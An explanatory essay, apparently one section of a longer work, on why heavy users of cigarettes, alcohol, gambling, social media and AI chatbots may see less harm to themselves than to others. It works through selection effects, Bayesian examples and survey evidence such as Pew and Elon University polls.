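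Later experiments make the original finding harder to interpret. In *Optimism where there is none*, Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022) ran three preregistered versions of the task with 300 people, using neutral events. People still seemed to update their estimates more in one direction than the other, although they had nothing to be optimistic about. The results also varied between samples and methods of analysis. When all the events are bad, good news always means a lower number than expected, so a tendency to revise numbers down more easily than up would look exactly like optimism.

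The dispute remains open, and no version of the task has satisfied both sides. Even if the asymmetry is real, it explains only part of what Ray believes. The volunteers in the first experiment had no particular stake in robbery or Alzheimer's disease, and a tendency everyone shares cannot explain why smokers doubt the danger of cigarettes more than non-smokers do.

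## Explanations without self-deception: selection, experience and delay

Smokers may doubt the danger of cigarettes more than non-smokers do because people who underestimate it are more likely to start. This explanation requires no wishful thinking, since people make honest mistakes about the danger in both directions.

### People who underestimate the harm are the ones who start

Suppose a habit does everyone 10 units of harm and gives everyone 8 units of benefit. Nobody should take it up, but people don't know exactly how harmful it is. Their estimates follow a bell curve around the true value, with a standard deviation of 4, and anyone who estimates the harm at less than 8 takes up the habit.

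The cut-off of 8 is half a standard deviation below the mean, so about 31% of people become users. The standard formula for the tail of a bell curve gives their average estimate:

users' mean estimate = 10 − 4 × φ(0.5) / Φ(−0.5) = 10 − 4 × 0.352 / 0.309 ≈ 5.4

Here φ(0.5) is the height of the standard bell curve half a standard deviation from its centre, and Φ(−0.5) is the share of people below the cut-off. For the 69% who abstain, the mean estimate is 10 + 4 × 0.352 / 0.691 ≈ 12. So on average, users underestimate the harm by nearly half and abstainers overestimate it by a fifth, although the average estimate across the whole population is correct.

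In *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (2004), the economist Eric Van den Steen argues that, in general, someone who picks the action he thinks most likely to succeed will more often have overestimated its chances than underestimated them. This mistake can also make later evidence against it easier to dismiss. If Ray is convinced that smoking does him little harm, he has some reason to blame his cough on a cold. Van den Steen's *Skill or Luck?* (2002) shows that people who reason this way tend to put their failures down to bad luck, which makes it harder for them to learn.

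Selection would explain why smokers in Viscusi's surveys gave lower estimates of the death toll than non-smokers did. It could also explain why smokers rate their own risk below the average smoker's. Someone who started because he thought cigarettes would do *him* little harm need not have thought the danger to other smokers was unusually low.

The effect is weaker when people's estimates differ less. With a standard deviation of 1 instead of 4, about 2% of people would take up the habit, and their mean estimate would be 7.6. Selection also requires people to act on their estimates, and a boy who starts smoking at fifteen because his friends smoke may never have made one.

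### Why careful reasoners escape the effect

The users in this example could avoid their mistake. If they knew that the habit does everyone 10 units of harm, they would ignore their own impressions and abstain.

In reality harm varies, so a personal impression may contain some information. Suppose that true harm averages 10 across the population, with a standard deviation of 3, and that each person gets one impression of his own harm, with a random error whose standard deviation is 4. By Bayes' rule, he should combine the impression with the population average:

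best estimate = 10 + 0.36 × (impression − 10)

The weight of 0.36 is 3² / (3² + 4²), the share of the variation in impressions that reflects real differences between people. A man whose impression is 5 should therefore estimate his harm at 8.2 and abstain. The table compares a population whose members follow this rule with one whose members treat their impressions as accurate.

| How people judge | Share who take up the habit | Users' mean estimate | Users' mean true harm |
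|---|---|---|---|
| Combine the impression with the average | 13% | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Trust the impression alone | 34% | 4.7 | 8.1 |

In the first population, individual users are still wrong, but their errors cancel out, so on average they are right to believe that the habit harms them less than it would harm most people. In the second, users have neglected the base rate, and the habit does them slightly more harm than good.

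Selection therefore makes users too optimistic only if people neglect the base rate or have different priors, meaning beliefs held before seeing any evidence. Van den Steen assumes different priors. If Ray and his sister have always disagreed about cigarettes, and neither has evidence that the other lacks, each will think the other is mistaken and neither will move towards the average. Economists call such people rational because they respond correctly to new evidence. That definition leaves open why Ray should trust his own prior more than his sister's.

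People can also neglect selection when they learn from others. *Investment strategy and selection bias* (Jehiel, 2018) models investors who look up past projects that would have made the same impression on them as the one they are considering, and who invest if the average return on those projects exceeded the cost. They see only projects that someone chose to carry out, usually because that person had a good impression of them, so they become too optimistic and invest too much. A student who judges heavy drinking by the heavy drinkers he knows may make the same mistake, since some of them drink heavily because alcohol agrees with them unusually well.

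### Finding out too late

Some harms, including addiction, are easier to judge after starting than before. Orphanides and Zervos (1995), in *Rational Addiction with Learning and Regret*, assume that an addictive product harms some people more than others, that people have beliefs about how much it would harm them, and that they revise these beliefs correctly as they consume it. Unlike addicts in an earlier economic theory, who foresaw all the consequences and had nothing to regret, addicts in this one regret both their past consumption and their first estimate of the harm, although every decision was the best they could make given what they believed at the time.

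Consider two gamblers, Maria and Tom, who are both prone to addiction without knowing it. Maria thinks there is a 20% chance that she is prone, and Tom puts his own chance at 1%. Each occasionally returns to the casino only to recover a loss. Suppose each such visit should triple their estimate of the odds that they are prone. Maria will think she is probably prone after two of these visits, but Tom will need five. If the addiction takes hold after four, Maria can stop in time but Tom can't, even though he has drawn the right conclusion from every visit. Orphanides and Zervos likewise conclude that, among people prone to addiction, those who believe "it could not happen to them" are the most likely to be drawn into a harmful addiction.

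Tom may or may not have been biased at the start. If 10% of people are prone to addiction and he had no special reason to think himself safe, his estimate of 1% was a mistake. If nobody in his family had ever had trouble with gambling, the estimate may have been reasonable, and he was unlucky. We can't tell from an addict's regret whether he was biased, because a bad outcome alone does not show that his estimate was wrong.

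### Harmed users quit or die

People often give up a habit when they discover it is hurting them, and some who continue die from it. Suppose 1,000 people take up a habit and it noticeably harms 300 of them. If 60% of the harmed and 20% of the others later quit or die, 120 harmed and 560 unharmed users remain. The harmed then make up about 18% of current users, although the habit harmed 30% of those who took it up.

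A researcher who expects 30% of current users to report harm will think that many of them are in denial, even if they all answer correctly. If users judge the danger by looking at one another, they will underestimate it and conclude that the habit harms fewer than one person in five.

Hoorens and colleagues saw a similar problem in their survey during the first COVID-19 lockdown. Respondents who had already caught the disease were well enough to fill in a questionnaire, so their cases had probably been mild. Experience of an illness usually makes people less optimistic about it, but these respondents had some reason to expect a second infection to be mild too.

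Quitting early also stops people from learning more. A girl whose first cigarette makes her sick may never smoke again, and so never find out whether her reaction was typical. Le Mens and Denrell (2011) show that systematic errors can arise when people's experience is a biased sample, even if they process it perfectly and know how they got it. Most people can err slightly in one direction while a few err badly in the other, so this finding is compatible with the table, where the careful users' errors cancel out on average.

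When effects appear quickly, this process should mislead abstainers more than users, because users keep getting evidence that could correct them. But smokers get little such evidence about lung cancer until they are old.

### Taking good health as a sign of safety

Until a smoker falls ill, his health seems to be evidence that smoking isn't harming him. How much this should reassure him depends on when the harm usually appears. Suppose that 15 of 100 smokers will get lung cancer by the age of 75, but only one of them before 50. Of the 99 who reach 50 without it, 14 will still get it, so their risk has fallen only from 15% to about 14%. If 12 of the 15 had fallen ill before 50, the remaining 88 would have a risk of about 3% and good reason to feel relieved.

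People seem to take comfort quite widely from not having had a problem so far. Weinstein (1987), in *Unrealistic Optimism About Susceptibility to Health Problems*, surveyed 296 adults in New Jersey about 32 hazards, with each person answering for about a third of them. Participants compared their own risk with that of other people of their age and sex, and said how far they agreed that someone who has not had the problem by their age is unlikely to get it. They tended to be more optimistic about the hazards for which they agreed more strongly, with a correlation of −0.82 between average agreement and average risk rating. Average agreement did not go beyond "agree somewhat" for any hazard.

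Yet the link almost disappeared when Weinstein compared people who had rated the same hazard, with a typical correlation of 0.13. If the belief made people optimistic, those who held it most firmly should have been clearly the most optimistic. Part of the −0.82 correlation may come from the nature of the hazards. People were most optimistic about drug addiction and drinking problems, which many may have seen as signs of a weak character that would have shown itself by now.

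Older people agreed more that a problem that had not yet appeared was unlikely to come. But smokers have little reason to trust a clean record as they get older, since most of the harm from smoking comes after fifty. Drinkers may also be reassured by having had no problems so far. Of the people who drank at least four times a week, only 18% thought they had an above-average risk of a drinking problem, while 77% of those who never drank put themselves in the lowest risk category.

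### How smokers respond when they fall ill

If smokers misjudge their risk because they are still healthy, they should correct that judgment when they fall ill. *Do Smokers Respond to Health Shocks?*, by Smith, Taylor and colleagues, tests this with the Health and Retirement Study, which in 1992 and again in 1994 asked Americans in their fifties and early sixties how likely they were to live to 75. Between the interviews, some had a first heart attack, a stroke or another serious illness that smoking makes more likely. Others had a serious illness with no established link to smoking, such as prostate cancer or diabetes that put them in hospital.

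The table shows by how many percentage points each kind of illness lowered people's 1994 estimates, compared with those of similar people who had given the same estimate in 1992 and had not fallen ill.

| | Current smokers | Former smokers | Never smoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness linked to smoking | 12 | 7 | 11 |
| Other serious illness | 0 | 7 | 6 |

(The exact figure for smokers with other illnesses was a rise of 0.8 points, too small to distinguish from no change.)

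Smokers do not dismiss all bad news about their health. But they were wrong to ignore illnesses not linked to smoking, which raised the chance of dying before the next interview by 2.5 percentage points, almost as much as the 2.9 points for illnesses linked to smoking. They may have been watching for the diseases they had heard about in warnings and taken less notice of the rest.

Smith and colleagues conclude that smokers react more strongly to smoking-related illness than other people do. The evidence for this is weaker than for the contrast between the two kinds of illness, since the smokers' 12 points is hardly more than the 11 for people who had never smoked. The researchers also classified people by whether they smoked in 1994, so anyone who fell ill and promptly quit counts as a former smoker. The table's figure for smokers who fell ill therefore covers only those who kept smoking.

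Smith and colleagues also held three focus groups in North Carolina. Former smokers said that their own illness or a relative's had influenced their decision to quit. When smokers quit because they are ill, a sample of current smokers loses people who have been harmed. Several current smokers had learned from public information campaigns that the heart and lungs recover within a few years of quitting. This information was accurate, but it gave them a reason to delay. They were still much younger than their grandparents had lived to be, so they concluded that they had plenty of time to quit.

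### Knowing more about oneself than about others

Ray knows that he eats well and has his chest examined every year, but he doesn't know whether other smokers do the same. Chambers and Windschitl (2004), in *Biases in Social Comparative Judgments*, suggest that knowing less about others is one cause of egocentrism, the tendency to overlook other people when comparing oneself with them. Egocentrism could also explain the Cardiff results. Facts about oneself come to mind first and more easily.

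Moore and Small (2007), in *Error and Bias in Comparative Judgment*, argue that even people who give equal thought to themselves and others can misjudge how they compare. A student who answers every question on an easy test correctly cannot be sure that the others did too, so she sensibly guesses that they scored a little lower. On a test where she knew none of the answers, she would guess that they did a little better. Most students will then think they are above average on the easy test and below average on the hard one. These effects grew when Moore and Small gave people better information about their own scores and shrank when they gave them better information about other people's scores.

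The same reasoning applies to precautions. Suppose that 90 of 100 heavy drinkers never drive after drinking and have a 1% chance of a crash each year, while the other ten have an 11% chance. The average is then 2%. If the careful drinkers guess that only 70% of heavy drinkers are this careful, they will estimate the average at 4%. They are right about their own risk and that it is below average, but they think it is a quarter of the average when it is half.

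This mistake is about other people, so it cannot explain errors in absolute estimates, such as those made by the heavy smokers who overestimated their own chance of reaching 75.

Knowing little about other people's drinking does help to explain why heavy drinkers underrate their own by comparison. Moore and Small point out that it is reasonable to use oneself as evidence about others when one knows little else. If the typical drinker has 10 drinks a week, a man who has 40 might guess that others have about 16. He would know that he drinks more than average but not how much more, as was true of most of the drinkers at risk of dependence in the survey by Garnett and colleagues. But any guess between 10 and 40 would still make him an above-average drinker. The quarter of them who thought they drank an average amount or less must have had another reason, such as heavy-drinking friends or a wish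 to believe it.

### Telling these explanations apart from motive

If selection is the whole explanation, smokers should already have low estimates of the danger before their first cigarette, and smoking should not lower them further. Suppose an army gave cigarettes to some recruits by lottery, and the winners smoked them. Because chance decided who smoked, selection predicts that winners and losers would go on judging the danger alike, whereas motivated reasoning predicts that the winners would come to see less danger. The closest real evidence comes from surveys that followed smokers through quitting and relapse. It favours motivated reasoning, because people justified smoking less after they quit and more after they relapsed.

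Selection also predicts that people who never took up smoking would expect twenty cigarettes a day to harm them more than it harms the average smoker. A wish to defend smoking could not produce that answer, because they have no habit of their own to defend. Survey researchers rarely ask them this question.

Weinstein found that optimism was unrelated to how serious people thought a hazard was (the correlation was 0.01) and weaker for hazards that people worry about more. This is evidence against the idea that people claim to be safe in order to calm their fears, because they should then claim it most for the most frightening hazards. Chambers and Windschitl add that people who are anxious or in a bad mood are less optimistic about their risks, and say they knew of no experiment in which a threat to self-esteem had increased the bias.

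They also describe a study in which nursing students judged a randomly chosen nursing student less likely than the others to get divorced or suffer other misfortunes. The students had nothing to gain from flattering a stranger. They may have given too little thought to the group when comparing one person with it.

But most of this evidence comes from people with no particular habit to protect. The heavy caffeine consumers in Kunda's experiment did have one, and there the seriousness of the disease mattered. Perhaps motive contributes little to ordinary comparative optimism but adds to it in heavy users.

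Delay is harder to separate from motive because, in Kunda's theory, people are also freer to believe what they like when the evidence is weak, as it is for harm that has not yet appeared. A lung scan would be a better test because it can show present damage. A smoker misled by good health should trust a bad scan as readily as an equally surprising good one, whereas a smoker who wants to go on smoking should look for faults mainly in the bad one. The experiments with an invented enzyme deficiency came close to this test, but the bad result was probably also more surprising than the good one.

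## When a heavy user has good reason to think they are the exception

Some heavy users really are exceptions, and a few may have good evidence for thinking so. But anyone who believes it has to answer an argument based on the record of other people who believed the same:

1. Most heavy users who think the habit is less dangerous for them than for others are wrong.
2. My grounds for thinking so are no better than theirs.
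3. If my grounds are no better, I should be no more confident than their record justifies.

The conclusion is that I should doubt that I am the exception.

Whether smokers are right to think they are the exception depends on what exactly they believe. Most who predict that they won't get lung cancer are right, and so are most who think their risk is below the mean for smokers. But nearly all who think their risk is at most twice a non-smoker's are wrong.

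The five studies by Harris and colleagues tested for wishful thinking. A smoker can misjudge his risk without it, so the studies do not refute the premise. He may also be wrong only about other people's risk. *Exploring the Causes of Comparative Optimism* (Shepperd, Carroll and colleagues, 2002) cites a review which found that people rate themselves safer than others mainly because they overestimate the risk to others. Someone who makes this mistake should lower his estimate of other people's risk rather than raise his estimate of his own.

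The premise also concerns only the heavy users who believe they are exceptions. Suppose a habit harms 60 of 100 heavy users. If 20 of those 60 and 30 of the other 40 think they are exceptions, then 30 of the 50 believers are right, even though the habit harms most heavy users. To find out how many believers are right, researchers have to follow them and see whether the habit harms them. Klein notes that very few have done this.

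### Grounds that other people share

Ray feels safe because he eats well, feels healthy and means to quit. Many smokers who will get lung cancer could say the same. Jefferson and colleagues describe Victor, who runs regularly and so thinks he is less likely than other people to have heart trouble. Running may well protect him, but he does not know how much other men of his age and class run.

People may also misjudge their risk by comparing themselves with someone unusually vulnerable. Shepperd and colleagues describe an experiment by Perloff and Fetzer in which participants compared their own risk with a friend's. They chose a different friend for each hazard, usually one especially vulnerable to it. A smoker who thinks of a friend with a terrible cough, for example, will feel safe by comparison.

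Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo call a forecast based on the details of one's own case the inside view, and one based on the record of similar cases the outside view. According to Shepperd and colleagues, people tend to judge themselves by their own details and the average person by the base rate. When people predict how soon they will finish a task, they think about what will help them and overlook what could get in the way, so they usually expect to finish sooner than they do. Under the argument from other people's errors, Ray should start with the outside view and leave it only for a good reason.

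Heavy users have good reason to think they are the exception if they have evidence that mistaken users usually lack. Suppose two people leave a party feeling fit to drive, and one is drunk. The feeling is poor evidence for either, because drunk people often have it. But the sober one also remembers drinking only water, which few drunk people do, so she has no need to doubt herself just because many drunk drivers are wrong about being fit to drive.

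But Ray may think his healthy diet is as good a reason as her glass of water. If he wants to go on smoking, he is badly placed to judge whether his reason makes him an exception. It would help if he decided what would count as a good reason before finding out whether he has one.

### Which smokers to compare oneself with

Ray could object that the outside view depends on which group he is put in. He is a man who smokes twenty cigarettes a day, but he is also a smoker who eats well and whose grandfather lived to ninety. This is the reference class problem again, and he might hope to avoid it by defining his risk as how confident he is that smoking will harm him.

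In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that versions of the reference class problem arise for people who define probability as a degree of belief, and for several other theories, although philosophers usually regard it as a problem for those who define probability as a frequency. Devanesan (2023) makes a related point about medicine in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*. A doctor who calls a patient's probability a degree of belief still has to decide which facts about the patient should count, which is the hard part.

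The problem gives Ray no reason to prefer a low figure. If he can choose the group with the healthy grandfathers, a critic can just as fairly choose men who have smoked for thirty years. A reasonable compromise is to use the narrowest group with good data, include the facts that count against him as well as those in his favour, and then adjust for anything the data leave out.

### How much a difference is worth

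How much a fact should change the risk estimate depends on how much more common it is among people who escape the harm than among people who suffer it. Suppose Ray starts from a lung cancer risk of 15% and learns one of the facts below. The percentages are illustrative.

| Fact about Ray | Smokers who get lung cancer with this fact | Smokers who escape it with this fact | Ray's new risk |
|---|---|---|---|
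| He exercises | 50% | 60% | 13% |
| His lung function is normal | 40% | 65% | 10% |
| A genetic test is favourable | 10% | 40% | 4% |

Exercise hardly changes the estimate because so many of the men who get lung cancer also exercise. Even after the genetic test, his risk is twice the 2% he claims. To lower the estimate from 15% to 2%, he would need a fact about himself that is nearly nine times as common among smokers who escape lung cancer as among those who get it.

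He also can't count the same advantage twice. If the 15% figure already came from men who exercise, he should not lower it again because he exercises. He also should not treat normal lung function as separate evidence if it is only a result of the exercise.

Another advantage of a test is that Ray does not choose the result. If he looks through twenty facts about himself for reassuring ones, he will find some whatever his risk. But he would have to accept a bad result as readily as a good one, and he could still read too much into a good one. Klein reports that over-optimistic people are more likely to believe that lung cancer depends much more on genes than on smoking. Ray would also learn little about his heart from a favourable genetic test for lung cancer.

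### What feeling fine is worth

The same calculation shows how far good health should reassure a heavy user. Suppose a habit eventually harms half of the people who have it. If 90% of those it will harm feel fine now, and so do 95% of the others, then the chance of harm for someone who feels fine is

0.5 × 0.90 / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 49%.

Feeling fine has lowered the chance of harm by only about one percentage point. It would lower the chance much more if the harm showed early, so that only 20% of the people it will affect still felt fine.

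| | Chance of harm for someone who feels fine | Chance of harm for someone who does not |
|---|---|---|
| Harm shows late | 49% | 67% |
| Harm shows early | 17% | 94% |

When harm comes late, ten years of feeling fine may be little stronger evidence that a heavy user will escape it than one year, because mostly the same people feel fine every year. If each year were a separate piece of evidence as strong as the first, ten good years would lower the user's chance of harm to about 37%.

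The harms of a habit can also appear at different times. A man who has drunk heavily for ten years without missing work has some evidence that he will not lose his job because of drinking. He has much less evidence that his liver is healthy, because liver disease can develop for years without symptoms.

### Being wrong and being irrational

Jefferson and colleagues point out that a heavy user who overestimates his safety may have had too little information or been misled, so his mistake is not necessarily due to bad reasoning.

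They are less forgiving of egocentric thinking, since Victor has no good reason to ignore the possibility that other men run too. If his optimism rests on an unjustified belief about how much control he has, the optimism is also unjustified.

The main evidence Jefferson and colleagues give for irrationality is that people seem to learn more from good news than from bad. Someone may have reasons to think the average does not apply to him, but then he should discount good and bad news about the average equally. Jefferson and colleagues also cite experiments in which the imbalance was larger when people judged their own risk than when they judged the risk of someone similar. This is a sound account of what would make the optimism irrational, but it relies on experiments on how people update their beliefs, and researchers still disagree about what those show.

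People reportedly become less optimistic shortly before they learn an outcome. A heavy smoker could ask himself how confident he would be that his lungs are healthy the night before he gets the results of a scan. If he would be much less confident than he is today, despite having no new evidence, at least one of the two levels of confidence is wrong. It might be the later one, since people sometimes expect the worst to protect themselves from disappointment.

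### Resolving to quit against the odds

Ray's intention to quit is perhaps his most important reason for feeling safe. Shepperd and colleagues suggest that smokers may rate their own risk below that of similar smokers because they expect to quit and do not expect the others to. On the outside view, this is a weak reason, because many of the others also intend to quit.

In *Belief and Difficult Action*, the philosopher Berislav Marušić asks how anyone can seriously resolve to do something when the evidence suggests a significant chance of failure. His answer gives more weight to the first-person view. Whether Ray quits is largely up to Ray, so he should decide what to do instead of predicting his behaviour from the odds. Marušić thinks Ray can then rationally believe that he will quit, even if most people in his position fail.

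Comparing Ray with a man who depends on a lottery makes this more plausible. Suppose that 30% of smokers who resolve to quit succeed. The other man is certain to quit if he gets into a clinic, but the clinic admits only 30% of applicants, by lottery. He can't influence the draw, so he should put his chance of quitting at 30%. If Ray treats his own failure like a lost draw, he seems to forget that he would be the one lighting the cigarette.

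Marušić thinks that a person making a resolution must take account of how difficult it will be to keep, but should not treat their own choice as something to predict. However, people sometimes need the prediction to choose well. A gambler who thinks only that quitting will be hard may decide to rely on willpower and keep meeting his friends at the casino. If he thinks he will probably fail, he has a much stronger reason to ask the casino to ban him. Marušić accepts that people planning in this way should sometimes look at themselves as an observer would, but it is then hard to see why, when they make the resolution, they should ignore what they learned.

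Once the gambler has arranged the ban, the failures of people who relied on willpower are weaker evidence of his own chances, so he may be able to expect success without going against the evidence. *The Promising Puzzle* defends a similar answer for promises. It holds that promising against the evidence is morally wrong, but that our evidence often supports the belief that we will do what we or others have failed to do before.

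The dispute depends partly on whether a serious resolution requires believing that one will succeed. According to a post published by Oxford University Press (2015), this requirement is reasonable, though people who make commitments usually don't look up how often similar people succeed. But it seems Ray could resolve to quit, put his chance of success at one in ten and work hard to improve it.

Even if Marušić is right, his argument covers only what Ray will do. It gives Ray no reason to think that cigarettes harm him less than other people. When Ray decides whether to buy life insurance or get screened, he should still allow for the chance that he will fail to quit.

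### What changes people's minds

Reminding people of their risk factors does not seem to make them less optimistic about their own risk. Weinstein and Klein tried presenting this information in several ways in *Resistance of Personal Risk Perceptions to Debiasing Interventions* (2002, reprinted from 1995), and failed to reduce people's optimism. Shepperd and colleagues suggest that people already know their risk factors but judge themselves by what they plan to do about them. In an experiment by Gerrard and colleagues, women marines who reviewed their own risky behaviour came to rate their risk lower.

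People do take figures about the average into account when they estimate their own risk, although they may still adjust them too far in their own favour. In a 1996 experiment by Rothman and colleagues, which Shepperd and colleagues describe, some participants received figures that were 50% too low and others received figures that were 50% too high. Compared with people who saw accurate figures, the first group gave lower estimates for themselves and the second group gave higher ones.

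Reading about other people's precautions can also narrow the gap between how people rate their own risk and how they rate someone else's. Dolinski, Kulesza and colleagues (2021), in *Media intervention program for reducing unrealistic optimism bias*, asked Polish adults to rate the chance that they and a friend would catch COVID-19, on a scale from 1 to 11. People who had read nothing beforehand rated their own chance at 5.65 on average and the friend's at 6.22. Those who had read an article about people following the health rules gave average ratings of 5.99 and 6.08, a difference that was not statistically significant.

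In a second experiment, however, the gap disappeared among people who watched videos of others ignoring the rules. A third experiment reproduced both effects, so it is unclear what message a health agency should send. Closing the gap may also do little for a heavy user. If Ray learns that other smokers eat well and plan to quit, he may stop thinking he is safer than they are, but only because he now thinks their risk is lower.

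Personalised feedback on drinking avoids this problem to some extent because it tells a person where he ranks. The Swiss students who received such feedback through an app cut down more than the control group. But the feedback corrects only a mistaken belief about how one's drinking compares with other people's. A man who learns that he drinks more than 90% of people can still think he tolerates that amount better than they would or, like the former serviceman who tried a similar app, that everyone else is lying.

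People who know the user may have better evidence than he does about some harms. Suppose a wife would say that drinking is harming her husband in 80% of cases where it is, and in 20% of cases where it isn't. If he starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that it is harming him, her saying so should raise that to 80%, a much larger change than feeling fine produced when the harm came late. Her opinion is weaker evidence if she drinks as much as he does or is angry with him about something else.

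Outsiders can also be too pessimistic. Shepperd and colleagues mention a study in which observers with detailed information about a student overestimated how long the student would take to finish a task. Friends of a student who drinks heavily might likewise underestimate his chance of quitting.

A trial period of abstinence tests more directly whether someone can stop. Suppose 90% of drinkers who are not dependent can go a month without alcohol, but only 40% of those who are dependent can. A man who thinks there is a 50% chance that he is dependent should lower that estimate to about 31% if he lasts the month and raise it to about 86% if he fails. Failure is stronger evidence than success, because many dependent drinkers can manage a month. He should decide beforehand what counts as failure, or he may excuse drinks at a wedding. Anyone who might be physically dependent on alcohol should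 see a doctor first, because stopping suddenly can be dangerous.

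## Surveys in which people see harm to others but not to themselves

Researchers can check smokers' beliefs against death rates, but they have no measure as solid for social media or AI chatbots, and much of the public evidence about harm comes from opinion surveys. In these surveys, people usually see more harm to others than to themselves. Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and Mental Health* (2025) reports on an autumn 2024 survey of 1,391 American parents and their children aged 13 to 17. The table gives the teenagers' answers, except for the 41% figure, which comes from Pew's *10 facts about teens and social media*.

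| Effect of social media | On people their age | On themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly negative | 48% | 14% |
| Neither | 41% | 58% |
| Mostly positive | 11% | 28% |

At least 34% of teenagers must think that social media are bad for their peers without thinking the same about themselves. Each of them could be right, so this doesn't show that they are fooling themselves.

### Third-person perception and the bias blind spot

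The sociologist W. Phillips Davison described this pattern in *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (1983). In one story he cited from the Second World War, Japanese aircraft dropped leaflets on Iwo Jima telling Black American soldiers not to risk their lives in a white man's war, and commanders withdrew the unit the next day. Davison knew of no sign that the leaflets had influenced the soldiers. The white officers had apparently acted because they feared how the leaflets would affect other people.

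Researchers now use "third-person perception" for the belief that media affect other people more than oneself, and "third-person effect" for what people do because of it, such as supporting censorship. A meta-analysis of 32 studies found an average effect of r = 0.50, which converts to a gap of a little over one standard deviation. The gap was larger among college students and in non-random samples, so national polls should show a smaller one. Sun, Pan and Shen covered 106 studies in *Understanding the third-person perception* (2008) and also found the perception robust. But repeating a study that only collects people's opinions about themselves and others can't show whether either opinion is wrong.

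Pronin, Lin and Ross described a related pattern in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002). People rated themselves as less prone to various biases than the average American, their classmates or other travellers at an airport. In a follow-up, people who had rated themselves better than average read how this tendency could have affected them, but still insisted that their ratings were accurate. A smoker could similarly read the research on unrealistic optimism and conclude that only other smokers are biased.

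Pronin later argued that people look for bias in themselves by examining their own thoughts, but look for it in others by watching others' behavior. Bias usually leaves no trace in people's thoughts, so they find none in themselves. People may judge harm in a similar way. A girl who asks herself whether Instagram is hurting her may not feel hurt, while she can see her friend posting at two in the morning.

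Davison thought that people tend to overestimate the media's influence on others. The bias blind spot suggests that they underestimate its influence on themselves. Either error would produce the gap in Pew's table, but the gap could also appear if people judged both correctly.

### How everyone can be right

Suppose that social media affect 100 teenagers as follows. Fourteen of them lose 10 points of wellbeing, 26 gain 2 points and the other 60 are unaffected. The average effect is

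(14 × −10 + 26 × 2 + 60 × 0) / 100 = −0.88.

If all 100 know this, all of them can truthfully say that social media have a negative effect on people their age, but only 14 can truthfully say that they are harmed themselves. The gap would be 86 points, much larger than the 34 points in Pew's survey, even though nobody would be wrong.

This depends on what the teenagers mean by a "mostly negative effect on people their age".

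| What they could mean | Is it true of these 100 teenagers? |
|---|---|
| The average effect is a loss | Yes, 0.88 points each |
| Social media harm more people than they help | No, 14 against 26 |
| Social media harm most people | No, 14 out of 100 |

Pew's respondents may have meant any of these. If they meant that most teenagers are harmed, their answers contradict what teenagers report about themselves. But a teenager who has read about classmates with eating disorders or about a suicide could well mean that the average effect is harmful, since a few very bad outcomes can outweigh many small benefits.

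A habit can also harm people other than the user. Suppose a man spends his evenings chatting with an AI model instead of visiting his neighbour. He may feel fine while the neighbour becomes lonely. If many people do the same, each can be right that the technology is making society lonelier and that their own use does not make them lonely.

### Finding out which belief is wrong

Numerical answers would allow the same test that Weinstein used for risk. If the 100 teenagers each estimated the effect on themselves in points, accurate answers would average −0.88, the correct answer about the average teenager.

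Pew's three answer options do not allow this check, because "mostly negative" could mean a loss of one point or of ten. If a researcher scored the answers as −1, 0 and +1, the 14 harmed and 26 helped teenagers in the example would produce an average of +0.12 for themselves, against −1 for their peers, even though everyone answered correctly. Harris and Hahn found a similar scale problem in comparative ratings of risk.

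Suppose teenagers rate social media's average effect on their peers at −3 and on themselves at 0, where negative numbers mean harm. A researcher couldn't tell from these ratings which belief to correct. She would need to measure the real effect on teenagers like them, for example by paying a random half of a group to stay off social media.

| Measured average effect | What the teenagers got wrong |
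|---|---|
| −3 | They missed the harm to themselves |
| 0 | They imagined the harm to their peers |
| −1 | They understated their own harm by 1 point and overstated their peers' by 2 |

Karen Douglas and Robbie Sutton ran a similar study of persuasion in *The hidden impact of conspiracy theories* (2008). One group of students rated their agreement with statements about the death of Diana, Princess of Wales. A second group read conspiracy theories about her death, then reported what they now thought and what they remembered thinking before, and estimated both for other students. Comparing the two groups showed how much the reading had changed people's opinions. The readers accurately judged how much other students' opinions had changed, but underestimated how much their own had changed.

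This is much better evidence than a gap between two opinions, and it shows that the error is in how people judge themselves. But the students were judging the effect of a few pages they had just read. A teenager judging the effect of five years of social media has more experience to go on, but more other things could also explain how she feels.

### One general question or several specific ones

The same teenagers reported much more harm to themselves when Pew asked about particular parts of their lives. Forty-five percent said social media hurt the amount of sleep they get, and 40% said it hurt their productivity. Fewer said it hurt their grades (22%) or mental health (19%). Also, 45% said they spend too much time on social media, up from 36% in 2022.

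At least 31 of every 100 teenagers said that social media made them lose sleep but did not call its overall effect on them negative. They may have weighed the lost sleep against benefits to their friendships, which 30% of teenagers said social media helps and only 7% said it hurts. Teenagers know both the good and bad effects social media has on them, but they may know much less about how their peers benefit from it. In that case, they would overestimate the harm to their peers even without any wish to think well of themselves.

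These answers make blanket denial an unlikely explanation for the 14%. Someone protecting a flattering view of her own habits would presumably not admit that she uses an app too much and sleeps badly because of it. But lost sleep is easier to admit than poor mental health, which girls reported more often than boys (25% against 14%). The survey can't show whether the girls were harmed more or were only more candid.

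In a Pew survey, parents blamed social media more than their children did. Among respondents at least somewhat concerned about teenagers' mental health, 44% of parents and 22% of teenagers named social media as the thing that hurts it most. Pew says it did not set out to establish which group was right.

### Critical thinking and dependence on AI

In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) report on an Elon University poll of 1,505 American adults in May 2026, of whom 1,163 used large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Of all the adults, 55% were not confident that other people would keep their ability to think critically, and 15% were confident. Among the users, however, 42% said AI had improved their own critical thinking, and only 8% said AI had worsened it.

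This gap looks much bigger than the one among teenagers, but the two questions differ in more than who they are about. The first is about what will happen to people in general as AI advances, while the second is about what has happened to the user so far. People who do not use AI, perhaps because they distrust it, also answered the first question. And a person can doubt that others will keep an ability without expecting most of them to lose it.

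Users judged themselves more harshly on another question, with 39% saying they were growing overly dependent on language models for answers instead of thinking for themselves. Only 8% said their critical thinking had worsened, so at least 31% reported growing dependence without reporting a decline in critical thinking. In the same poll, 51% said they felt lazy or took easy shortcuts at least some of the time when using a chatbot, and 22% said they had felt manipulated.

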